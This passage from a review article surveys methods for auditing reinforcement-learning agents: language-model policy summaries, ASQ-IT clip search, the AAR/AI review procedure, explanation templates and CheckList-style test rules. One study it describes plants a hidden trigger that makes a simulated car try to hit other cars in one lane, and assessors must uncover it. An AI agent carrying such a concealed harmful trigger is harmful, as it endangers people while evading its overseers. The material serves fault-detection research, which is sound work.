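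To check the texts, Admoni and colleagues asked graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning to watch about two minutes of each agent and write their own summaries. Counting partial matches as half, the language model's summaries covered about 81% of these experts' points, and the experts agreed with about 82% of the points in the model's summaries. None of them accepted the statement that one agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles", which may have been made up. But the experts had seen far less of the agents' behavior than the language model was given, so they may also have rejected some true statements.

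Omissions are harder to detect. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of episodes has only about a 40% chance of appearing in 50 of them. If it does appear, the software that describes the episodes has to record the relevant details, and the language model has to include them in its summary. Choosing a summary near the average of the ten could then discard an observation that only one of them contained. A newer language model might write a better summary, but it couldn't recover details missing from the descriptions.

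*From Agent Failures to Text Policies* (2026) gives another reason to check such texts. It reports on a system that drew rules for future action from records of an agent's attempts at tasks. In a manual check of 32 rules, only 7 were usable strategies supported by the records. Another 9 were plausible but too general, and 16 were shortcuts, wrong or malformed. These results show that a language model can draw poor conclusions from detailed records. They don't give an error rate for policy summaries, because describing what an agent did is a different task from writing rules for future action.

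Admoni and colleagues suggest adding clips that show each behaviour described in the text. An assessor could use these to catch some invented behaviour, but would still need to look at other episodes to find what the summary left out.

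## Letting assessors ask questions and follow a review procedure

With most of the methods so far, software chooses what the assessor sees. In the study of the simulated car that sometimes lost control, the students with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips often guessed the cause correctly but couldn't request the clips that would have tested their guess. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes the search system that let the other eight students request such clips.

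### Searching recordings of play

ASQ-IT works on a library of recordings, which the researchers make by running the agent and saving every state. Someone who knows the task then defines a set of *predicates*, descriptions that are either true or false of a state, such as "the car is in lane 1" or "the car is behind another car". Software works out which predicates hold in each recorded state. None of this requires access to the agent's Q-values or neural network, so an outside auditor could use the system with only a simulator that runs the agent.

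The user fills in a query from drop-down menus. They can describe the first state of the clip, the last state, and a condition that has to stay true, stop being true or give way to another condition in between. For example, they might want clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4, and has a car in front of it all the way. ASQ-IT turns these choices into a formula in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about how things change over time:

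(lane 1 ∧ behind) ∧ X(behind U lane 4),

where ∧ means "and", X means "from the next state on", and U means "until". A car that starts in lane 1 behind another car, and then stays behind a car until it reaches lane 4, satisfies the formula.

To find a match, the program reads the recording forwards until it reaches the first state where a matching clip could end, then reads backwards to find where that clip starts. Suppose five successive states show the car in lanes 2, 1, 1, 3 and 4, and the user wants any clip from lane 1 to lane 4. The program reads forwards to the fifth state, where a match ends, then back to the third, where it finds the car in lane 1. It returns states three to five and resumes the search at the sixth. Because it reads each state at most twice, it can handle long recordings, and in the researchers' tests a search took about a fifth of a second.

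The menus are a compromise. In pilot studies, people who could write whatever they liked produced requests such as "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log", which are too vague for a program to match. The menus for the driving simulator allow 30,000 different queries. At one query a minute, trying them all would take 500 hours, so assessors still have to know what to look for.

Amitai and colleagues first tested whether people without training in logic could understand the queries. They gave 40 people recruited online six multiple-choice questions about matching queries to clips or descriptions, then excluded two who had finished suspiciously fast. On four of the questions, about 90% of answers were right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip. The results show that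 people can read queries, but the questions didn't test whether they can think of useful ones.

### Testing a guess about the cause

In the harder study, with 13 graduate students, the car switched to a policy that tried to hit other cars whenever it was in the second lane and just above another car on the screen. To check that both conditions matter, an assessor who suspects this needs to see the car in the second lane with no car below it, and above another car in a different lane. If it drives normally in both situations and tries to hit other cars only when the two conditions occur together, the guess is probably right.

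One student followed this plan almost exactly. After watching two example clips, they suspected that the problem was either the combination of being in lane 2 and above another car, or just being above another car. They searched for the combination and saw the car start to lose control. They then searched for "above" in any lane, but most of the clips showed lane 2, so they specified other lanes for the start and end. Finally, they tested lane 2 alone and ruled it out. The menus had no option for "not in lane 2", which several users asked for afterwards.

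Six of the eight students who could search revised their first guesses. Four of those six ended with a better answer, and none ended with a worse one. Of the four who finished with the exact trigger, two had not included it in their first guesses, and one of those two had begun with a theory that the car was trying to catch up with faster traffic. However, one student became more confident after searching in an answer that was only partly right.

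The students who could search watched 30 clips on average while testing their guesses, and those with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV watched 47. Nearly all of the difference comes from the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV student who viewed clips 108 times; the other four in that group averaged 32. If groups this small can show a benefit from searching, it was that the clips people saw were more useful, not that people needed fewer of them.

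Seeing the same behavior in every clip can also be less conclusive than it feels. In a warm-up task with a different planted fault, one student was convinced after the car did the same thing in all 12 clips. ASQ-IT picks at random among the clips that match, so the earlier formula for a clean sample applies, at least roughly. Twelve clips without an exception still leave room for exceptions in up to 22% of such situations.

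### What a search can't return

The planted fault suited ASQ-IT unusually well because the menus included both "lane 2" and "above". Three of the eight students proposed causes that had not come up in the warm-up task, such as the car's speed, which the menus didn't include. If speed had been the real trigger, the students could have watched the car crash in every lane without being able to isolate the cause. Whoever defines the predicates therefore has to anticipate what might matter, and a fault that surprises them may well involve something they left out.

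The students also knew that a trigger existed and what it made the car do. An auditor usually has to discover a problem before looking for its cause. Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with a HIGHLIGHTS summary to get a general impression, then using queries to investigate anything odd. This would help with faults that appear in the summary. To find other faults, an assessor could search for each item on a list of dangerous situations.

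A computer can record far more play than a person can watch, so searching a library of recordings makes rare behaviour much easier to find. A library of about 3,000 independent episodes will probably contain a behaviour that occurs in one episode in a thousand, and a good query would find it in seconds. But the library also limits the answers. If the agent never met a situation during recording, ASQ-IT returns nothing, and the assessor can't tell whether the agent would cope with it. To find out, they would have to put the agent in that situation, for example with the detours that Frost and colleagues used.

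Assessors can overlook that a query specifying the end of a clip excludes attempts that ended differently. One student asked for clips ending in lane 1 to see whether the car could get there or would crash trying. The experimenter had to explain that the system would return only the successful attempts. To see the failures as well, an assessor has to describe the start of the clip and leave the end open.

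Amitai and colleagues also suggest that a language model could translate ordinary English into queries. Users would then not need the menus, but their questions could still be vague. The assessor would need to check that the formal query matched the intended question, since a plausible mistranslation would return real clips that answer a different one.

### A review procedure from the US Army

Even when assessors see the right clip, they can miss the fault in it. The US Army devised the *after-action review* in the mid-1970s to help people learn more from training exercises they had just finished. A leader takes the group through what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and how to do better. In *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020) adapted this into After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI), a procedure for one person assessing an agent. The ten people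 who ranked the noughts-and-crosses agents used a version of it after each game.

*After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found a moderate benefit from after-action reviews of human performance. This supports AAR/AI only indirectly, because soldiers review their own actions, can say what they were thinking, and are supposed to improve. In AAR/AI, an outsider reviews an agent that can't join the discussion, so the assessor needs some other explanation of its decisions.

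The researchers tested the procedure on a custom game built with StarCraft II. Two AI players fight in two lanes, and each has a base at its end of each lane. The game has up to 40 decision points, 30 seconds apart. At each one, a player can buy buildings that each produce one soldier per round, or invest in more income. Each of the three types of soldier is good against one of the others. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If all four bases survive, the player with the weakest base loses.

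The agent chooses by looking two rounds ahead. One neural network ranks the possible purchases, another predicts the state that both players' purchases would produce, and a third estimates each side's chances from there. The explanation is a tree diagram of these predictions. At the eighth decision point of one game, one branch of the tree contained a fault. The enemy had a single building for making immortals, the most expensive soldiers, but the agent predicted that two immortals would appear in the next state. The seven steps apply to this decision as follows.

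1. The *facilitator*, who runs the session, explains the evaluation and the rules of the game, including the rule that a building makes one soldier per round.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective, which is to win by destroying an enemy base or keeping its own bases healthier.
3. The replay pauses, and the assessor writes down which lane they expect the agent to build in and what they expect it to buy.
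4. The assessor watches the round and writes down what the agent did.
5. The assessor suggests why the agent did it, then opens the tree. Following the branch with the fault, they count one building and two immortals, which the rules don't allow, and mark that part of the diagram.
6. The assessor writes down what should change, here that the agent should predict one immortal at most, and can give the problem a label such as "counting error".
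7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for other decisions, the assessor looks back over all of them. Several counting errors would suggest that the agent's forecasts of enemy strength are unreliable in general.

Someone who only watched the game would not see this fault, because the two immortals exist only in the agent's prediction. A viewer might see the fault's effects, such as the agent spending too much on soldiers that are good against immortals, but would have to guess the reason.

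In the first study of AAR/AI, 11 students each reviewed eight decisions from one game. All but one found the procedure helpful, and several said that it kept their thinking organised. The study had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether the procedure helped them find more faults. Some students read too much into the diagram. One was "certain" that the agent was carrying out a plan to destroy a particular base, although the agent never looked more than two rounds ahead.

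### Ten faults, with and without the procedure

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) ran the controlled experiment reported in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*. Their 65 participants had all played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours, and none had taken a course in AI. A coin toss assigned 33 of them to the procedure and 32 to a comparison group. In online sessions of about two hours, everyone watched the same agent lose the same game and looked for problems in its reasoning at decision points 8 and 15. They could spend 10 to 40 minutes on each point.

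Both groups saw the same tree diagrams, which contained ten faults, five at each of two decision points. Half the faults were in the agent's predictions of future states and half in its estimates of who would win. In one, a damaged base regained health, which is impossible in this game. In another, buying one more marine, the cheapest soldier, cut the agent's estimated chance of winning from over 99% to 0.1%. All ten had occurred in training, but the researchers exaggerated nine of them because people in pilot studies had rarely noticed the originals.

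The comparison group also followed part of the procedure, predicting the agent's move and describing what it did. Only the AAR/AI group had to say why the agent had done it and what they would change, both for the move and for every problem they reported. That group also had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, and could label problems. The experiment tested these differences together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

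Khanna and colleagues gave one point for marking a fault in the right place and one for describing it, with half a point for a partial description. Reporting the same fault twice earned nothing extra. With ten faults, the maximum was 20 points. They then calculated two measures:

recall = points earned / 20,

precision = points earned / (2 × number of reports).

*Recall* is the share of what was there that a person found, and *precision* is the share of what they reported that was correct. Someone who submitted 13 reports and earned 5 points would have a recall of 5/20, or 0.25, and a precision of 5/26, or 0.19.

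| | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 32 |
| Mean number of reports | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Mean recall | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Mean precision | 0.179 | 0.116 |

The procedure nearly tripled recall, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.0001). People who submit twice as many reports usually find more, but they often raise more false alarms too. Here precision also rose, so the AAR/AI group wasn't just reporting indiscriminately, though the evidence for that rise is much weaker (p = 0.046).

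More people in the AAR/AI group than in the comparison group found each of the ten faults. Khanna and colleagues say the AAR/AI group was almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but this figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 10% of the comparison group found a fault, the odds of finding it were 1 to 9. Six times those odds is 6 to 9, which is a probability of 40%, so the AAR/AI group would be four times as likely to find it.

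Even with the procedure, people missed more than three-quarters of what they could have found. The researchers had made the task easier in some ways by picking two decisions with faults, trimming the diagrams to the relevant parts, and exaggerating most of the faults. Nobody in the comparison group found the one fault that wasn't exaggerated. But the participants were amateurs with two hours to learn a game, a diagram and a procedure. Khanna and colleagues think the time limit lowered recall, and a professional with a week might do much better.

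Precision was below 20%, which understates the share of reports that described real problems. The facilitators told participants, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem", but the scoring counted only the ten chosen faults. Someone who reported a poor strategic choice by an agent that was about to lose could have been right and still received no credit. Repeated reports of a real fault also lowered precision.

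Participants whose labels named a type of error, such as "bad prediction" or "battlefield counting issues", tended to score higher. Khanna and colleagues suggest that labelling helped these participants notice patterns. But people who understood the game better would probably have written better labels anyway, and the experiment had no AAR/AI group without labels.

### From one decision to a whole game

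In the controlled experiment, the researchers chose the decisions to review in advance. *Why did my AI agent lose?* (Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues) extends AAR/AI so that the assessor can choose them. The review starts with the whole game. Timeline charts show the health of each base, the forces in each lane, and the agent's estimated chance of winning with each possible purchase. The assessor notes on a form when something interesting happened, then goes through the usual steps for the chosen decisions and opens the tree diagram where they want more detail.

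The researchers illustrate this with a real game that their agent lost and an invented user called Jane. Jane sees on the chart that the agent's base in the bottom lane starts losing health quickly at decision 13. The enemy had begun to build up its forces in that lane at decision 11, when it bought nine marines instead of the single immortal the agent had predicted. Jane expects the agent to respond in the bottom lane at decision 12, but it buys soldiers for the top lane. In the tree, most of the agent's options have an estimated 98% to 99% chance of winning, so she concludes that it underestimated the threat.

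An importance score could easily have missed this decision, because most of the estimates were between 98% and 99%, and the gap between the best and second-best options was probably no more than about one percentage point. Jane found the decision by looking at the health of the base and the number of soldiers, neither of which depends on the agent's estimates. This is an advantage of showing the assessor the course of the game, at least when a mistake has visible consequences in that game.

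Jane also notices that the estimated chances of winning swing wildly from decision 13 onwards. In the tree for that decision, two purchases that differ by one marine have estimated chances of 98.7% and 0.5%. She reports this as a fault.

The scenario shows that the charts and the tree contain enough information to trace a lost game to a flawed prediction, but it doesn't show that a real user would trace it that way. Jane makes no false starts, and her inventors had built the agent and knew where its faults were. Tabatabai and colleagues did not test the tool with users. A review that starts from a defeat also misses faults in games that the agent won, perhaps because its opponent failed to exploit them.

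Jane's reading of the charts also doesn't establish that the purchase at decision 12 lost the game, because the enemy's nine marines might have won anyway. To check, an assessor could restart the simulator at that point, have the agent buy soldiers for the bottom lane, and see how often it still loses.

### Seeing too little or missing what is there

Dodge and Burnett's peephole suggests that people judge agents badly because they see too little. The AAR/AI researchers came to suspect another cause, the effort of working out how to review an agent. In *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues argue that participants in their earlier studies spent much of their mental energy on this and had less left for understanding the agent.

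The controlled experiment is the best evidence for this view. All ten faults were on the screen for both groups, yet the comparison group earned only 8% of the points. Showing that group more decisions would not have helped with the faults they had already overlooked. Similarly, most people in the 14-decision study saw both examples of how the agent treated tanks but didn't work out the rule.

Making more information available doesn't ensure that people will use it either. In a second study by Dodge and colleagues, participants could expand the tree diagram to see more of the agent's options. Of the 21 people with usable screen recordings, 10 only moved the diagram around or zoomed in, so they never saw more than the opening view.

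Better organisation can help people without taking more of their time. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compares two summaries of how several agents divide up their work. On average, people answered 3.1 of 6 questions correctly with a separate graph for each agent, and 4.25 with a table of who does which task and a list of rules about task order. They took about the same time with both. But the separate graphs didn't show how the agents coordinated, so some of the improvement may have come from better information rather than better organisation.

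Whatever review procedure they follow, assessors can find a fault only if it appears in the cases they see and they notice it there. The people in Frost and colleagues' experiment who had seen an agent only in its familiar room could not have learned from those clips, however long they studied them, that it usually failed in the room next door.

A procedure can even reduce the number of decisions an assessor sees, because it takes time. People in the 14-decision study took two hours to get through them all, and people in the controlled experiment reviewed two decisions. Dodge and colleagues allowed five to seven minutes for each round of questions in their first study. At that rate, an assessor would need between three and five hours to review all 40 decisions of one long game.

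The earlier detection formula gives a rough idea of when the extra time is worthwhile. If a fault appears in one decision out of ten, and the two recall figures are treated as the chance of noticing it when it appears, an assessor who looks at 14 decisions without the procedure has about an 11% chance of finding the fault. If the procedure doubles the time per decision, they review only 7, but their chance rises to 15%. The procedure stops improving their chance when each decision takes about 2.9 times as long, the ratio of the two recall figures.

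Choosing better cases adds more than either change alone. If a selection rule raises the share of decisions with the fault from 10% to 50%, the chance of finding it becomes 44% without the procedure and 58% with it. These figures are illustrative because recall in the experiment measured partial credit for ten particular faults, but they show why an auditor should combine selection with careful review.

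Khanna and colleagues confirmed that the AAR/AI group spent significantly more time on both decisions, so some of the improvement may have come from looking for longer. A third group, told to keep searching for a fixed time but given no special questions, would have helped to separate the effect of the extra time from that of the procedure. If that group had done equally well, an auditor could set a fixed search time instead of using the procedure.

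The procedure's effect on mental workload is harder to judge. The two groups gave similar answers on a standard workload questionnaire, and the AAR/AI group didn't report feeling significantly more rushed. But 14 of the 65 participants didn't complete the questionnaire, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. In the earlier studies, some people found the questions repetitive. One saw little need for written notes because they trusted their memory. That is risky, given how much the people ranking agents forgot about games they had just watched.

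Dodge and colleagues suggest letting assessors decide where to pause and answer the questions. That would reduce the repetition, but they would probably pause at moments that already looked odd, and the procedure would no longer make them examine decisions that seemed fine. As a compromise, assessors could choose some of the decisions and the rest could be picked at random.

Assessors may not need to search for some kinds of fault. Khanna and colleagues originally found theirs by writing scripts that flagged predictions that broke the rules of the game, then checking the results by hand. Once someone has written the rule that a base can't regain health, software can check every prediction the agent makes against it. Software can't as easily determine whether buying soldiers for the top lane was a mistake, so judging decisions like that is a better use of an assessor's two hours.

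## Using templates to examine many cases at once

The rules in Khanna and colleagues' scripts are *test templates*, general statements about correct behaviour that software can apply to thousands of test cases. *Explanation templates*, the forms that Dodge and Burnett wanted to study in bulk, produce explanations without defining correct behaviour. Researchers use test templates to look for faults in an agent and explanation templates mainly to look for faults in the explanations, though an odd explanation sometimes reveals a fault in the agent.

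### What happened to similar people

The example in Dodge and Burnett's paper is a program that predicts whether someone convicted of a crime will commit another. It comes from *Explaining Models* (2019), an online experiment in which Dodge and others asked 160 people whether such predictions were fair. The program is a classifier rather than an agent, because it makes one prediction about each person and takes no further action. It learned from US records that list each person's race, age group, earlier convictions, juvenile convictions and type of charge.

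One of the experiment's explanation templates reports what happened to similar people. As Dodge (2022) describes in *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI*, software searches the training data for people with exactly the same features and counts how many had the predicted outcome. The features allow at most 300 combinations, so exact matches are common. If there are none, the software shows the most similar person.

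For one person the classifier labeled likely to reoffend, the software found 151 matching people, of whom 93 (61%) had reoffended, which supports the prediction. For another person with the same prediction, it found 8 matching people, of whom only 2 (25%) had reoffended. Dodge and Burnett call the second explanation *self-refuting* because its evidence contradicts the prediction it is supposed to justify. Someone who saw only one of these explanations might approve of the template or reject it, depending on which one they saw.

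To see how the template behaves in general, the researchers generated an explanation for every case in the test set and plotted the percentages as a histogram. Many were near 100%, but some were near 50%, which supports neither outcome, and some were near zero. Dodge reports that in 16% of test cases, fewer than half of the matching people had the predicted outcome, and that in 24%, the figure was between 45% and 55%. These ranges overlap, so between 24% and 40% of the explanations gave the prediction no clear support.

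Dodge and Burnett argue that a study participant might miss this because self-refuting explanations are rare, but they make up 16% of cases. A person who saw six random cases, the number each participant judged in the experiment, would have a 65% chance of seeing at least one. Six cases are much less useful for estimating how common the problem is, because the standard error would be 15 percentage points, compared with about 1 for a thousand cases.

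The researchers originally made the histogram to compare this classifier with one trained on data they had processed to reduce bias. It showed that the two classifiers behaved very differently. The researchers came across the self-refuting explanations while making this comparison.

### Soundness and completeness

An explanation is *sound* if everything in it is true of how the system works, and *complete* if it leaves nothing out. Dodge and Burnett compare soundness to telling "nothing but the truth" and completeness to telling "the whole truth", and treat both as matters of degree.

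The template about similar people isn't very sound, because the classifier never looks up similar people. It gives each feature a weight, learned from all the training data, and adds the weights up. Dodge illustrates this by imagining a replacement program that predicts reoffending for everybody. The explanation would stay the same for anyone the original classifier had labeled likely to reoffend, even though the new program uses no information about them.

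A self-refuting explanation therefore doesn't prove that the prediction is wrong. If 60% of people with a certain combination of features reoffend in the long run, two or fewer in a group of eight would do so about 5% of the time by chance, and the explanation would then contradict a reasonable prediction. In a group of 151, a percentage that low would practically never occur. Plotting the percentages against the size of each group would help separate contradictions due to small numbers from those that need investigating. Dodge and Burnett similarly recommend looking for more evidence when a percentage is near 50%, and for the cause of the contradiction when it is near zero.

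Dodge now prefers explanations that depend on how the classifier decides, such as one that states which change to a person's features would reverse the prediction. A researcher could apply that template to a test set and count the predictions that depend on race. That count would be evidence about the classifier itself, whereas the counts of similar people are mostly evidence about its training data.

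### A deliberately bad alternative

Dodge and Burnett then imagine a colleague who wants to get rid of self-refuting explanations by changing the template. The original template gives the number of people who matched (80) and how many of them reoffended (20, or 25%), while the new one gives only the number of matching people in the training data who reoffended (20). The new template can never contradict a prediction, but it is less complete because it omits the 60 matching people who didn't reoffend.

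They expected most researchers to consider the new template worse, but couldn't measure how much worse. Some of the difference is easy to count. The new template hides three-quarters of the matching people in this case, and it would hide the contradiction in every test case that has one, which is 16% of them. These counts don't show how much the omission would harm someone relying on the explanation. A user study could test that for these two templates, but a designer has many other choices, such as whether to show the single most similar person, the ten most similar, or everyone within a certain distance.

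*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that might fill this gap for agents. A language model that writes and runs code would get a deliberately broken agent and a method for explaining agents, then try to repair the agent. The explanation method's score would be the repaired agent's performance. One planned fault is a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high. An explanation that hides contrary evidence ought to lead to worse repairs.

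This design has no results yet, and explanation methods that help a language model may not help a person. Rachum and colleagues sensibly plan to include repairs made without any explanation method. They cite an earlier benchmark, ALMANACS, in which no explanation method improved a language model's predictions.

### From single predictions to sequences of decisions

Applying the reoffending template to an agent would take more than replacing people with states. Researchers can draw a test set of people from existing records, but they would have to run the finished agent to collect states. They would also have to define similarity between states, because exact matches are rare when quantities such as health vary continuously.

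Finding an outcome to count is even harder. The records show whether a person reoffended, but there is no comparable record of whether an attack in a war game was the right move, because the reward that followed depends partly on later moves.

Gyevnar and Towers point out that agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so a researcher could review a good explanation of every action and still not see the larger plan. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) notes that recent frameworks for evaluating explanations mainly suit static supervised learning and don't transfer directly to agents.

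Some explanations of agents would be easy to study in bulk. The reward bars in Anderson and colleagues' experiment are a template because software fills in 24 bars at each decision. The software could do this for 10,000 maps and plot the penalty for harming allies that the agent expects each time it attacks an enemy. The agent's "paranoia", which only eight participants described, would probably show up as a large group of heavy expected penalties for attacks that harm no allies.

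### The 2009 origin of explanation templates

The earliest explanation templates that Dodge and Burnett could find already dealt with sequences of decisions. In *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) explained the advice of two systems, one that recommended university courses over three terms and one that prompted people with dementia while they washed their hands. In their templates, an action "is likely to take you to" a certain situation about λ times, and some versions compare this with the other actions. λ is the expected number of future visits to that situation, so it can be greater than 1. In the handwashing system, later visits count for less.

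The value of following a policy from the current state is

V = Σ λ(s) × reward(s),

where the sum runs over all the situations s. Each sentence of an explanation covers one term of this sum. An explanation is *sufficient* if the terms it mentions, plus the lowest possible reward for everything it leaves out, add up to more than the value of any other action. It is *minimal* if it uses as few terms as possible.

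Suppose the recommended courses have a value of 100, of which 90 comes from graduating on time and 10 from covering enough subject areas, and no reward is below zero. If the next-best courses are worth 80, a sentence about graduating on time is enough. If they are worth 95, the explanation has to mention both.

Khan and colleagues generated explanations for many starting states and counted the terms in each. In the handwashing system, 382 explanations used two to six of 19 possible terms. For course advice, 134 explanations needed one term and 48 needed two. When one term was enough, the next-best choice was worth on average 46% as much as the best, compared with 81% when two were needed. Explanation length could therefore help an assessor find close decisions, much as importance scores help find clear-cut ones.

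An assessor could also look for bad actions by searching for every state where the software can't generate a sufficient explanation, since none exists for an action that is worse than another. This works only if the probabilities and rewards in the model are right. Khan and colleagues estimated the course system's probabilities from the records of 14,000 students, and set its rewards for completing degree requirements. An agent that learned by trial and error often has only its own estimates, and a calculation based on wrong estimates can appear to prove that a bad action is best.

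Asking people whether they find the explanations convincing doesn't help much either. When 37 students judged three recommendations each, they initially disagreed with 26 of the 111, and the explanations changed their minds about 9 of those. Most of the remaining disagreements involved factors that the system ignored, such as a student's interests.

### Scoring explanations against an agent's record

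*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that comes close to the histogram idea for agents. It produces sentences of the form "I do this action when interference is low and throughput is high". The software replaces each measurement with a level such as low or high, groups the states in which the agent took a given action, and puts the conditions those states share into a template. The researchers also had language models write the sentences, but the models left out some of the information.

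The software then treats the sentences as rules and applies them to about 10,000 recorded steps in each of four tasks, including adjusting the tilt of mobile-phone antennas. This shows how many states the rules fail to cover, how often the same condition appears under different actions, and how often the rules pick the action the agent took. These are partial measures of completeness and soundness, which Dodge and Burnett lacked.

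A change that improves some measures can worsen others. When Terra and colleagues increased the number of levels from two to six, agreement with the agent rose from 75% to 80% and the average number of conflicting conditions fell from 2.9 to 0.6. But the explanations grew from about 15 conditions to 21, and the share of states that no rule covered rose from 2.1% to 5.5%.

High agreement can be misleading when decisions come in sequences. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, one set of comparisons produced rules that picked the agent's action 73% of the time. But when the rules controlled the cart, they earned only about 17% of the highest score reached in the task. A few wrong moves are enough to drop the pole, so it is valuable to test the rules by running them in the task, as Terra and colleagues did.

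Their method also favours common behaviour. Agreement was best when the software used only the most frequent 70% of states in each group, and they regard the rest as probable outliers. Leaving those states out is reasonable for describing what an agent usually does, but an auditor looking for rare failures would want to see them.

Rules can match an agent's actions without matching its reasons. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) checks explanations against known reasons by using a hand-written policy whose goals the researchers could read from its code. They generated explanations for every observation in a dataset and had a language model rank them, partly by whether they identified the right goal. Failing this test makes an explanation method suspect, but a method that passes could still misstate the reasoning of a neural network, which may be much harder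 to describe.

### CheckList for agents that plan

Test templates avoid some of these difficulties because they can check what an agent predicts or does without needing it to explain why. The best-known example is CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020 to test language-processing software. A template might negate sentences that express approval, in which case a program that labels opinions should change its answer from positive to negative. One template can produce thousands of tests.

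Lam and colleagues adapted CheckList to the agent in the two-lane game that the after-action review studies used. The agent looks two rounds ahead, and for each round its *search tree* includes up to 20 of its own purchases and up to 10 enemy replies. Neural networks predict the results, and a standard procedure combines the predictions into a decision. Assuming this procedure is correct, the tester can concentrate on the predictions. Each rule describes something that should never or hardly ever appear in them.

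| Type of rule | What it checks | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Static state | A single predicted state | Immortals are on the field, but no building could have produced them |
| Transition | A predicted change from one state to the next | A base gains health |
| Symmetry | Predictions for a state and its mirror image | Swapping the two lanes does more than swap the predicted forces |

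For static-state and transition rules, the software searches the predictions the agent made in recorded games. For symmetry rules, it creates new cases by swapping the lanes or the players in each recorded state and running the neural networks again.

The tester chooses a type of rule from a menu and writes a condition, such as "base health before is less than base health after", partly by clicking on the names of the quantities. The software converts the rule into a database query. A bar chart shows the number of violations at each decision point, and clicking on a bar opens the search tree with the violating predictions highlighted. In one example, the sixth decision point has 17 violations, including a prediction that a base's health will rise from 1,991 to 1,994.

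A gain of 3 points could be harmless imprecision, so the agent's developers counted only gains of more than 5 points when they tried the method. They picked a game that the agent had lost, although it won 80% to 90% of its games against various opponents. The game had 29 decision points and 103,520 predicted transitions. In 26,540 of them, about a quarter, the enemy's top base gained more than 5 points of health. In another 6,311, the agent predicted damage to an enemy base despite having no buildings to produce attackers.

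Lam and colleagues didn't show that these impossible predictions caused the defeat, and an agent can evidently make many such errors and still win most of its games. A researcher could find out which errors matter by correcting the predictions and checking whether the agent then makes a different purchase.

The 26,540 violations also come from one game, so they are little evidence of how often the problem occurs in others. The developers noticed that violations were most common when the agent's base was already weak, so games that the agent wins easily may contain far fewer.

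An overall error rate can make a fault look negligible when it is concentrated in a few places. The rule about immortals without a building had 663 violations, equal to about 0.6% of the game's predicted transitions. But 611 of them occurred at the last decision point, where they affected 17% of the 3,680 predicted states. The bar chart makes this concentration obvious.

### The rules that people think of

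Lam and colleagues also gave the system to seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning but had never seen the game. After a 30-minute tutorial, the students spent the rest of a two-hour session writing rules. They produced 126, of which 98 followed from the rules of the game and 12 described things that would be suspicious but not impossible. About two-thirds of these 110 appeared to be original rather than adapted from the tutorial's examples.

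Some of the rules exposed basic errors. A player who loses a base loses the game, so one student wrote a rule that the agent should predict no chance of winning in the top lane once its own base there has no health left. The agent broke this rule. Of the students' rules, 26 concerned wins or losses that the agent shouldn't have predicted.

The other 16 rules, about one in eight, were wrong. A mistaken rule can raise thousands of false alarms, so a tester needs to check a few of each rule's violations by hand before trusting the total. The number of valid rules is also a poor measure of coverage. One student wrote 41, mostly checks that a narrow set of quantities stayed within their limits. Another wrote only 13, but they fell into 10 of the 15 categories that the researchers identified.

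The study shows that people who know something about reinforcement learning can write useful rules for an unfamiliar game within two hours. It had no comparison group, so it's unclear whether the students would have found fewer faults by studying the search trees directly.

### Rules for agents without a readable search tree

CheckList for agents needs predictions about things people can name, such as buildings and health. Some agents, such as the game-playing system MuZero, plan with internal codes that nobody can reliably translate, and many others don't plan at all. For these agents, a tester can write rules about behaviour instead.

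Such rules often compare two runs, which software engineers call *metamorphic testing*. The tester only needs to know how the two results should be related, not the right answer for either. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that should use more thrust to land a spaceship when gravity increases. One rule in *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025) is that removing obstacles from an agent's path should not make its plan longer. In *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which tests agents built on language models, two descriptions of the same task, such as booking a meeting, should lead to the same final state, even if the agent takes different steps.

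*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) describes software that gets its rules partly from the agent. The software might find that a Pac-Man agent avoids going north when there is a wall to the north. A researcher specifies that the same should hold after a quarter turn, and the software writes the matching rules for the other directions. It then makes the agent follow them for 100 or 250 games. If the average reward rises significantly, the agent had probably failed to apply what it learned about one direction to the others.

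The researchers tested this in six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks. Depending on the task, between 5% and 16% of the rule sets revealed a weakness. But in three of the driving tasks, randomly generated rules revealed weaknesses more often than symmetry-based rules did. The agents in those tasks evidently had problems that the researchers' idea of a sensible rule didn't cover. The test also relies on average reward, so it could easily miss a rule that prevents one rare crash.

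Passing a rule is weaker evidence than breaking one. Gross and colleagues stress that such rules are necessary but not sufficient for correctness, and that many are too trivial or too broad to reveal faults. For example, a neural network that predicted no change in any base's health would never break the rule against health gains, but it would be useless for planning.

Software can now help testers think of rules. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes AutoMT, a system that uses language models to extract test rules from traffic regulations and create driving scenes to apply them to. This could keep testers from overlooking a regulation, but they could still miss a danger that no regulation mentions.

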